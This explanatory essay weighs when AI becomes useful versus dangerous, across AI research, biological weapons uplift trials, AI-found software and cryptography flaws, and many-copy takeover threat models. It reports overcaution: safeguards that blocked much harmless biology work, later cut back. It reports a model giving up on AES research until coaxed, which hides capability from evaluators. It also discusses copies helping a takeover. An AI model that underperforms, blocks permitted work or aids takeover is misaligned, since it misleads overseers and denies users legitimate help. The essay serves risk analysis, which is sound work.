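There is good evidence that AI provides the most basic kind of research help, which is speeding up people who stay in charge. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. The study is also a pilot on a single task, where progress can be measured by timing the program.

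AI can now run whole research projects that people have specified, if the problem has a good measure of success and quick feedback. Both of the Anthropic experiments on alignment are examples. They are real alignment research, and the agents did in days what would have taken people much longer. But people had built the benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

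No experiment shows current models reaching the next level, where AI replaces the best human researchers. Opus 5.5 beat a handful of experts at one part of the job, on problems that Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen because they were easy to score. They didn't test whether it could choose the problems itself, which is another part of the job. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and carried them through to finished papers. AI reviewers thought some of the papers might suit a workshop, but rated them low on novelty and on how widely the findings applied.

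These results may date quickly. The rejected papers came from Opus 4.8. In TasteVal, that model was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, a little over a third of Opus 5.5's figure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says such tests will continue regularly. A newer agent that abandoned a failing approach and found a better one in the same six days would be much stronger evidence of progress up the ladder than another record on a scored task.

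## Whether help with biological weapons arrives before help with research

The AI agents in these experiments did well when known methods were enough and badly when progress required a new idea. This pattern is concerning in biology because an AI could help someone make an existing biological weapon just by making known information accessible, while useful research has to discover something new. If AI gets good at passing on expert knowledge before it gets good at discovery, it will be dangerous in biology before it is useful for research, and there will be no window in which it is useful but not yet dangerous.

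### Ability without motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI help with biological weapons would be dangerous even though very few people want to start an epidemic. Anyone able to release a plague today is probably highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to. Most people who do want to kill at random lack the skill and discipline, but AI could give a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist. Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a long process and works out what went wrong at each stage, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer.

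The usual reply is that a chatbot leaves most of the work undone. The would-be attacker still has to get materials and equipment, handle them competently, and keep a secret project going for months. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most individual attackers are disturbed people, who may not have the patience for a project that takes months. But he considers this weak protection, because ideological terrorists have put great effort into attacks before, and one such attacker would be enough.

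How much protection these obstacles give is disputed. Materials may be easier to get than it sounds, because US law doesn't require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order for a dangerous sequence. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, in which case inexperience wouldn't hold an attacker back for long.

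### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures the kind of practical knowledge Amodei has in mind. Its 322 questions cover laboratory work with viruses. Many are about why an experiment failed, and some include images. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made the test, chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model of the time scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

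Models have since increased their lead over experts. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in September, scored 58%.

These scores may exaggerate the gap in knowledge, because a question counts as right only if the answer selects every correct option. Suppose each question has five statements to judge, and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who judges 90% correctly gets 59%. The experts would then be wrong on about a quarter of the statements and the model on a tenth, which is still a clear advantage for the model.

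The test is also no longer much use for comparing the best models. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on Anthropic's old version, but Mythos 5 leads by 59% to 55% on the recently updated one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many other benchmark tasks in dual-use biology also no longer separate models, and that recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risk.

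A model's knowledge helps an attacker only if the attacker can extract it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by giving novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score for comparison. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices lost some of the models' ability in how they asked questions or in which answers they believed.

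### Plans on paper

Developers have run trials that more closely resemble a real project. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

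Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet group. None was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Plans the model wrote by itself as an agent averaged 4.0, so the biologists made no detectable improvement.

The chance of a flawless plan can rise much faster than the average number of fatal mistakes falls. If each of the 18 points failed independently with the same probability, about one in 3,700 plans would be flawless at an average of 6.6 failures, and about one in 140 at an average of 4.3. At 1.8 failures, the level below which Anthropic would treat the result as notable, about 15% would be flawless. Real mistakes aren't independent, since everyone who uses the same model may get the same bad advice. That could keep the success rate at zero for longer, but it could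 also make the rate jump when a new model stops making the mistake.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe. Expert graders judged no plan both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out that it wouldn't work. But people with the right expertise could consistently use the model to produce largely feasible scenarios.

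Similarly, in tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview had the impression that it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one of them pointed out that people are also worst at noticing mistakes in those areas.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of hands-on work, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks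 that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled results across tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that models hurt, to 2.62. Amodei's essay puts the effect of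 mid-2025 models higher, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but ends just short of a tripling.

There were other signs of a small benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. Of the people with models, 69% learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. The 55% figure partly supports Jia and colleagues, because those beginners learned a skill often thought to need a mentor without AI or a teacher. More than nine in ten participants in each group still failed to complete the full sequence.

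Over the eight weeks, people with access to models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The people who used models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test for a link.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given bad advice, which was another cause of a result many observers had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. The paper drew on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials that a person could work out entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 of the participants with models requested the right materials and only 12 of them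 (21%) then succeeded, which makes the handwork look very hard. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had chosen both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the handwork may have been as high as 41%.

If everyone who attempted this task with a model had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose well may also have been better with their hands. But better models remove the obstacle of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, though they only checked the models' advice and did not watch anyone use it in a laboratory.

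### Why the three kinds of test disagree

Taken at face value, the results mean that a model can outscore every virologist on a test, cut the fatal errors in a plan by a third compared with its predecessor, and still make no clear difference to a beginner in the laboratory. These results are easier to reconcile if we consider who is asking the questions. Experts wrote the virology test in technical language and included the relevant facts in each question. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant, or that the cells in the dish look wrong. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture.

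The tests also measure different parts of the work. A knowledge test consists of separate questions. A planning test requires a plan that is correct at every step, but nobody has to carry it out in a laboratory, and Anthropic warns that a large gap between plan and execution remains even if the plan is perfect. In a laboratory, one early mistake can hide all the help a model gave afterwards. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, while the best scores on the virology test come from models a year newer.

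No trial design closely matches a real attacker's circumstances. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain unnoticed, and their participants practised separate skills but did not have to combine them into one project. But an attacker could take years instead of eight weeks, study at night, recruit a friend with training, or choose an easier goal. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. It recommends running them every six months and starting to pilot new designs that measure how much AI helps experts.

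The second recommendation matters because people with some training may be more dangerous users than novices. Those with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, so AI may bring them within reach of a weapon before it does so for novices. Developers have acted before the trials were conclusive. OpenAI, for example, put its stronger biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

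### When many people try

Even when each person's chance of success is tiny, a modest rise in it matters more if many people try. If n people each make an independent attempt with probability p of success, the expected number of successes is n × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 100 people try to make a biological weapon over some period, and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The multipliers come from the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues.

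| Case | People who try | Chance for each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.10% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Central estimate, 1.4 times | 100 | 0.14% | 0.14 | 13% |
| Top of the interval, 2.6 times | 100 | 0.26% | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1.4 times, and ten times as many people | 1,000 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 75% |

An effect too small for the trial to detect would raise the expected number of successes by 40%. The number of people who try makes a much bigger difference, and no trial measures it, because researchers recruit the participants. If AI makes a weapon look achievable to people who would never have considered one, the last row is closest to Amodei's worry. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

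Multiplying a laboratory result by the number of attackers assumes that the other obstacles stay the same and that the result carries over in full. Forecasters doubt that it would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. We would expect a doubling if about a quarter of the risk grew in proportion to laboratory success and the rest didn't change. Some of the rest presumably comes from accidents, which don't depend on how well a chatbot teaches beginners.

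The effects of defences multiply in the same way. If screening DNA orders stopped half of all attempts, it would more than cancel a 1.4-fold uplift, because 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

### The same knowledge in useful research

A scientist developing a vaccine asks many of the questions that an attacker would, and current models already help with some of them. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to find a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the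 model.

Nobody tested the strategies on a plant, so this is also only a result on paper. But the exercise shows how closely the two uses overlap. Anthropic ran it to learn about weapons, because its threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. That same ability made the model useful for protecting crops.

Everyday laboratory work is harder for the models. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked them to adapt published procedures to new experiments, using cases where working scientists had done the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. On a related test of designing complete experiments to assemble DNA, the highest score was only 30.6%, by GPT-6 Astra. According to *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), most plans came close but failed on something an experienced biologist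 would have checked, and few failed because the model lacked knowledge.

The best reason to doubt that misuse comes first is that an experienced biologist can do that checking and a novice can't. A model that is wrong one time in three still saves time for someone who can spot the errors, but an error that a novice misses may ruin months of work. Most people with the training to spot errors are doing ordinary research, so help with routine research probably reaches professional laboratories before the same model can help a beginner complete a weapon.

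The order is less comforting if AI counts as useful only once it can make major discoveries. Models remain weak at new ideas in biology, as they are in AI research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two leading experts in pandemic science who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. This weakness protects only against new weapons. If models learn to correct their own mistakes before they learn to invent, then for a time they will be able to guide a novice through known science but not yet make the discoveries that would justify the risk.

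One way to get through that period is to restrict access, as Anthropic does by keeping Mythos for approved organisations, but this hinders the scientists who are shut out. In August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping so much harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

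## Security and cryptography, where the useful ability is the dangerous one

In biology, some of the benefits of AI may arrive before the danger, because a trained biologist can get useful work out of a model whose mistakes would defeat a novice. Computer security leaves much less room for that, because defenders have to find the same flaws to repair a program that attackers look for to break into it. An AI that finds flaws better than people do becomes valuable to both groups at the same time. If the attacks it makes possible are bad enough to count as a catastrophe, there is no window between useful and dangerous in the ability itself.

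After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. An AI that could find flaws but not exploit them would therefore favour defenders. But a developer with thousands of reported flaws needs to know which ones are dangerous, and a working demonstration is often the most convincing evidence, so defenders also want AI that can exploit flaws. AI can also write new software with fewer flaws, which Anthropic gives as one reason for optimism. This doesn't help attackers, but it doesn't fix the software people already run.

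Whether such an AI does more good or harm therefore depends on who has access to it, who acts first, and how fast repairs spread. Suppose defenders get the ability L days before attackers do, and a repair takes R days to reach everyone who needs it. Attackers then have R − L days to exploit the flaw wherever it hasn't been repaired, or none if L is larger than R. Keeping a model from the public can increase L, but how much that helps depends on R, which can be anything from a day to many years.

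### Mythos Preview and software that people can patch

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from everyone else. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also exploit the flaws it found without human guidance.

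Anthropic attributed this strength to the model's broader skill at understanding and changing complex software. That supports Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, at least for these two abilities, since training an excellent programmer seems to produce an excellent hacker as well. But this is the company's own explanation, and Anthropic hadn't tried to train one ability without the other.

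Anthropic meant the restriction to give temporary protection. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it predicted that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Its partners were to use the head start to search their own code and test their systems, and Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of the model to them and some others.

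By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, roughly 1,500 a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws used to limit security, and the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. The model had greatly sped up the search for flaws, which attackers also do, while the work that only defenders have to do still moved at closer to human speed. Until people patch the flaws, a list of them is also very useful to attackers.

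In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A larger group can repair more software, but access could also leak from more places. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of a serious leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200.

### Fable, Mythos and the June directive

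Anthropic tried to serve the public and the defenders separately with its next generation of models. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely in June, was a limited version of Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 to a small group because of its hacking ability. In the later 5.2 generation, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so every Fable user has a model with the dangerous hacking ability, and only the safeguards prevent its use.

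The split between the public and restricted models separates people rather than abilities. Safeguards can do this only roughly, because a program's owner and an attacker may ask exactly the same question about it. The safeguards will turn away honest programmers if they are strict and help some attackers if they are loose. The split also fails if somebody bypasses the safeguards, because the public model can then do what the restricted one can.

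On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The government believed that people could bypass Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details, according to *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) by The Standing, an anonymous tracker of government actions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would have needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order.

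Anthropic objected to how the government handled the matter but complied by switching off both models for every customer, American or not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. The Commerce Department later allowed release to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

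Nationality is a poor way to identify defenders. Read literally, the order shut out a foreign engineer repairing a browser that millions of Americans use, but not an American criminal. In practice it shut out everyone, including the people with approved access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so defenders lost only their newest tool. But the episode shows that a restriction aimed at attackers can easily use up some of the time that defenders were supposed to gain.

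OpenAI later made a similar split. It announced a broad release of Astra in September but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others had signed an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", which they measured in months, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they called it the "defenders' window". This window is a lead in time over attackers, the L of the formula, not a range of ability in which the models are harmless. AI-assisted attacks did increase that autumn.

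### HAWK, a standard nobody used yet

In July 2026 Anthropic published a case in which this secrecy mattered little. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method computers use to check who a message or website really comes from. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new ones. An international team that included people at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI designed HAWK in response, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's selection process.

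Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for around $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the person who worked with Mythos Preview as trained in theoretical computer science but not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Most of that person's advice was about managing the project.

The attack cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving the number of bits removes far more than half the work. For the smallest version, the attack takes about 2³⁸ steps, some 67 million times fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁴ cryptographers had expected. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. But HAWK's appeal depended partly on its small keys, and Anthropic thought doubling them would remove many of the reasons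 to choose it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published everything on 28 July, including code that demonstrates it. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to warn or systems to update. Full publication harmed nobody and let other cryptographers check the result, but it would have been reckless for a scheme that banks relied on.

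Checking was easy in this case because anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that experts can quickly confirm a complete attack that runs in a few hours, but a subtle improvement in speed takes much more work to confirm. Anthropic's second result was of the harder kind. Mythos Preview found a way to attack a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster than before. This has no practical effect on the real cipher. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A defender who receives a similar claim about a system in use may need weeks to find out whether there is anything to repair.

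The AES work also showed how easily a developer can miss such an ability. At first the model declined to try, and replied that there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on problems they believe are impossible, and a few more messages kept it looking for something new. A company that had stopped after the first response would have concluded that the model couldn't do this research, and might have released it on that basis.

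In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, because the world is already replacing its old cryptography and has many candidates to test. If the mathematical problems behind the new methods survive attack by AI, people will have better reason to trust them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all of those problems. HAWK fits his argument well, because AI review removed a weak candidate while that was still easy to do.

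### The December findings

The next case was harder because it involved cryptography that people already rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They considered them no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards, the new methods designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

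The companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose their own methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

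In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) distinguishes these findings from papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The published papers describe theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum standards, and the attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. They slightly weaken confidence in the new standards, but Anthropic still told people to adopt them. The secret findings are a reason to abandon the old algorithms quickly.

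Outsiders can't tell how serious the secret findings are. Johnson notes that they might only weaken some assumptions or might break an algorithm completely. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, the cost of an attack gives defenders some protection for now, but that cost will fall as models and chips improve.

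Partial secrecy also had drawbacks. Rumours spread, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value. Every capable attacker also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The AES work suggests that knowing this helps even without the method, because Mythos Preview's first obstacle there was its belief that the problem was hopeless. But without any announcement, few organisations would have had a reason to hurry, so the government and the companies probably had no option that helped only defenders.

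### The request to pause

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had already asked the companies to stop their AI-powered cryptography research. According to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. OpenAI paused too. The report relies on two anonymous sources. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied, and gave one reason for the request, intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the work.

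The NSA was also considering permanent rules, which might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and to show the agency any significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Critics quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) doubted the plan could work. Clearances would probably exclude the companies' foreign researchers, even from work they had written themselves, and laboratories abroad would continue the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, a security expert. He also questioned whether anyone could trust the NSA with new attacks, since outsiders never know which of its two jobs is guiding its decisions.

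Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, set out the most careful case against slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports secrecy about discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to repair them. She objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and no one can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If legitimate researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness while defenders remain unaware of it. (She is also a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.)

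Recent events partly support her. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so a second team can make this kind of discovery, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. The findings also sped up repair. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla accelerated theirs.

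The case for a pause is strongest once that warning has gone out. A second, better attack on an old algorithm would help a thief a great deal, but it does little for defenders who already know they must replace the algorithm, because the replacement takes just as long. Research on the replacements can still help defenders, since finding a weakness there could change what people install. It could therefore make sense to pause only the research on attacking the old algorithms and keep testing the new ones, which would leave most of Goldwasser's argument intact. The reported rules don't seem to distinguish between the two kinds of research.

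### When restricted access can stand in for a window

| | HAWK | Flaws found with Mythos Preview | December 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relied on it | Nobody | Users of every major operating system and browser, among others | Users of some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Repair | Choose another scheme | Correct the program and install the update | Replace the algorithm in every system that uses it |
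| Time to repair | Withdrawn a day after publication | Varies; checking and patching are the bottleneck | First half of 2027 for the two companies; 2030 for US federal systems |
| Details made public | All | Some | None |

Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If defenders have that much lead time, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a software update each month, one in eight of the initially vulnerable machines will still be vulnerable when the lead ends. That is much better than having no lead, but an attacker who wants to disrupt a hospital may need only one of the remaining machines.

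Ninety days is far too short for cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses first and have plenty of engineers, may need until the end of June 2027, almost seven months after their announcement, and would be exposed for nearly four of those months. An executive order in 2026 had already moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If the work took until the end of 2030, those systems would be exposed for almost four years. Some equipment can't accept updates and will have to be replaced.

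The real gap could be longer or shorter. A rival with an equally good model might not look in the right place, or might lack the computing power to use what it found. But the companies had known of the weaknesses for some time before December, so part of any lead was already gone, and a theft could end the rest in a day. If the weaknesses affect encryption and not only signatures, new software won't protect old messages that someone has already recorded.

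Restricted access can therefore substitute for a capability window if the people who have it can finish the repairs before anyone else gets the same ability. Those people need to include the software's maintainers, who may be volunteers or foreigners, and the model and its findings need to be protected from theft. Finishing in time is partly achievable for ordinary software, and becomes more so as updates get faster. For cryptography in worldwide use, restriction can cover only part of the time that repairs take, so it is better to invest in systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends this because cryptography is now changing faster than people are used to.

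If defenders make the repairs, the same ability becomes safer to release, because a public model as good as Mythos Preview would find fewer flaws that attackers could still exploit. The upper edge of the window would then be above that model's ability. But a better model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and defenders would have to repeat the process, perhaps with less of a lead. Restricting who can use a model also doesn't stop the model from using its hacking skill against its own developer's defences.

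## Danger from many copies that are each below the threshold

Evaluators usually test one copy of a model, or a few, and give it a limited number of tries. Companies then run thousands or millions of copies of the same model. One copy may be far from able to cause a catastrophe that all of them could cause together, so testing a single copy can place the upper edge of the window too high.

Many copies can add to the danger in four ways. They supply more labour, and they can make more attempts at something that rarely succeeds. They can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless, or specialise and work together as an organisation.

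### How many copies there could be

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can then use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumed a human-level model that takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used to train it could run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computing could run 300 million copies for a year, and that many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

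Even if a company had rented its computers and spent its whole budget on training, investors who had funded the project when it was speculative would probably pay the same amount again once it had produced a human-level worker.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing was used in training. Greenblatt's guess about Anthropic's Mythos implies that training took a little over 3 × 10^26 operations. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, that would be enough to run only about 100,000 copies for a year.

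AI companies also have more chips than they use for any one training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5's output matched that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human software work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do.

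A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the memory shipped across the whole industry through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Amodei expects the resources a single developer uses to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies of it.

### More labour

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt estimated how much labour a company would have once AI could automate its research. He started with the computing power he expected around 2029 or 2030, which might run the equivalent of 100 million workers. He cut that to one million because matching the best researchers would take more computing power per worker. He then estimated how much faster than a person each copy could work.

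| Advantage over a human researcher | Factor | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks and writes faster | 5 | 5 |
| Works round the clock | 3 | 15 |
| Switches to a faster, weaker model for easy subtasks | 2 | 30 |
| Coordinates better, because copies can branch off with the same memory | 2 | 60 |

Greenblatt rounded the 60 down to 50. Because the number of chips is fixed, running the copies faster means running fewer of them, so the million workers become 20,000 that each work 50 times as fast as a top researcher. He guessed that OpenAI would have 2,000 to 5,000 researchers by then, equivalent to perhaps 200 to 400 top researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects far more copies, about a million superintelligent ones thinking at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, on 6% of a leading company's computing power.

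Speed is valuable because some parts of a job can't be divided among workers. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of work, 50 of which must be done in sequence. A thousand copies working at human speed would finish in about 51 days. Twenty copies working at 50 times human speed would supply the same amount of labour but finish in about two days.

Labour on this scale could help with a takeover even if no copy was cleverer than a good researcher. The company's staff couldn't read most of what the copies produced, and Greenblatt worries that the staff might even lose track of which code had run. But he says people disagree a lot about how much thinking helps with a takeover, since some obstacles are physical.

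### More attempts

The formula for many human attackers also applies to copies that try independently. If each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

An evaluator could easily miss a danger like this, because 100 trials of such a model have a 90% chance of producing no successes. The evaluator would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%.

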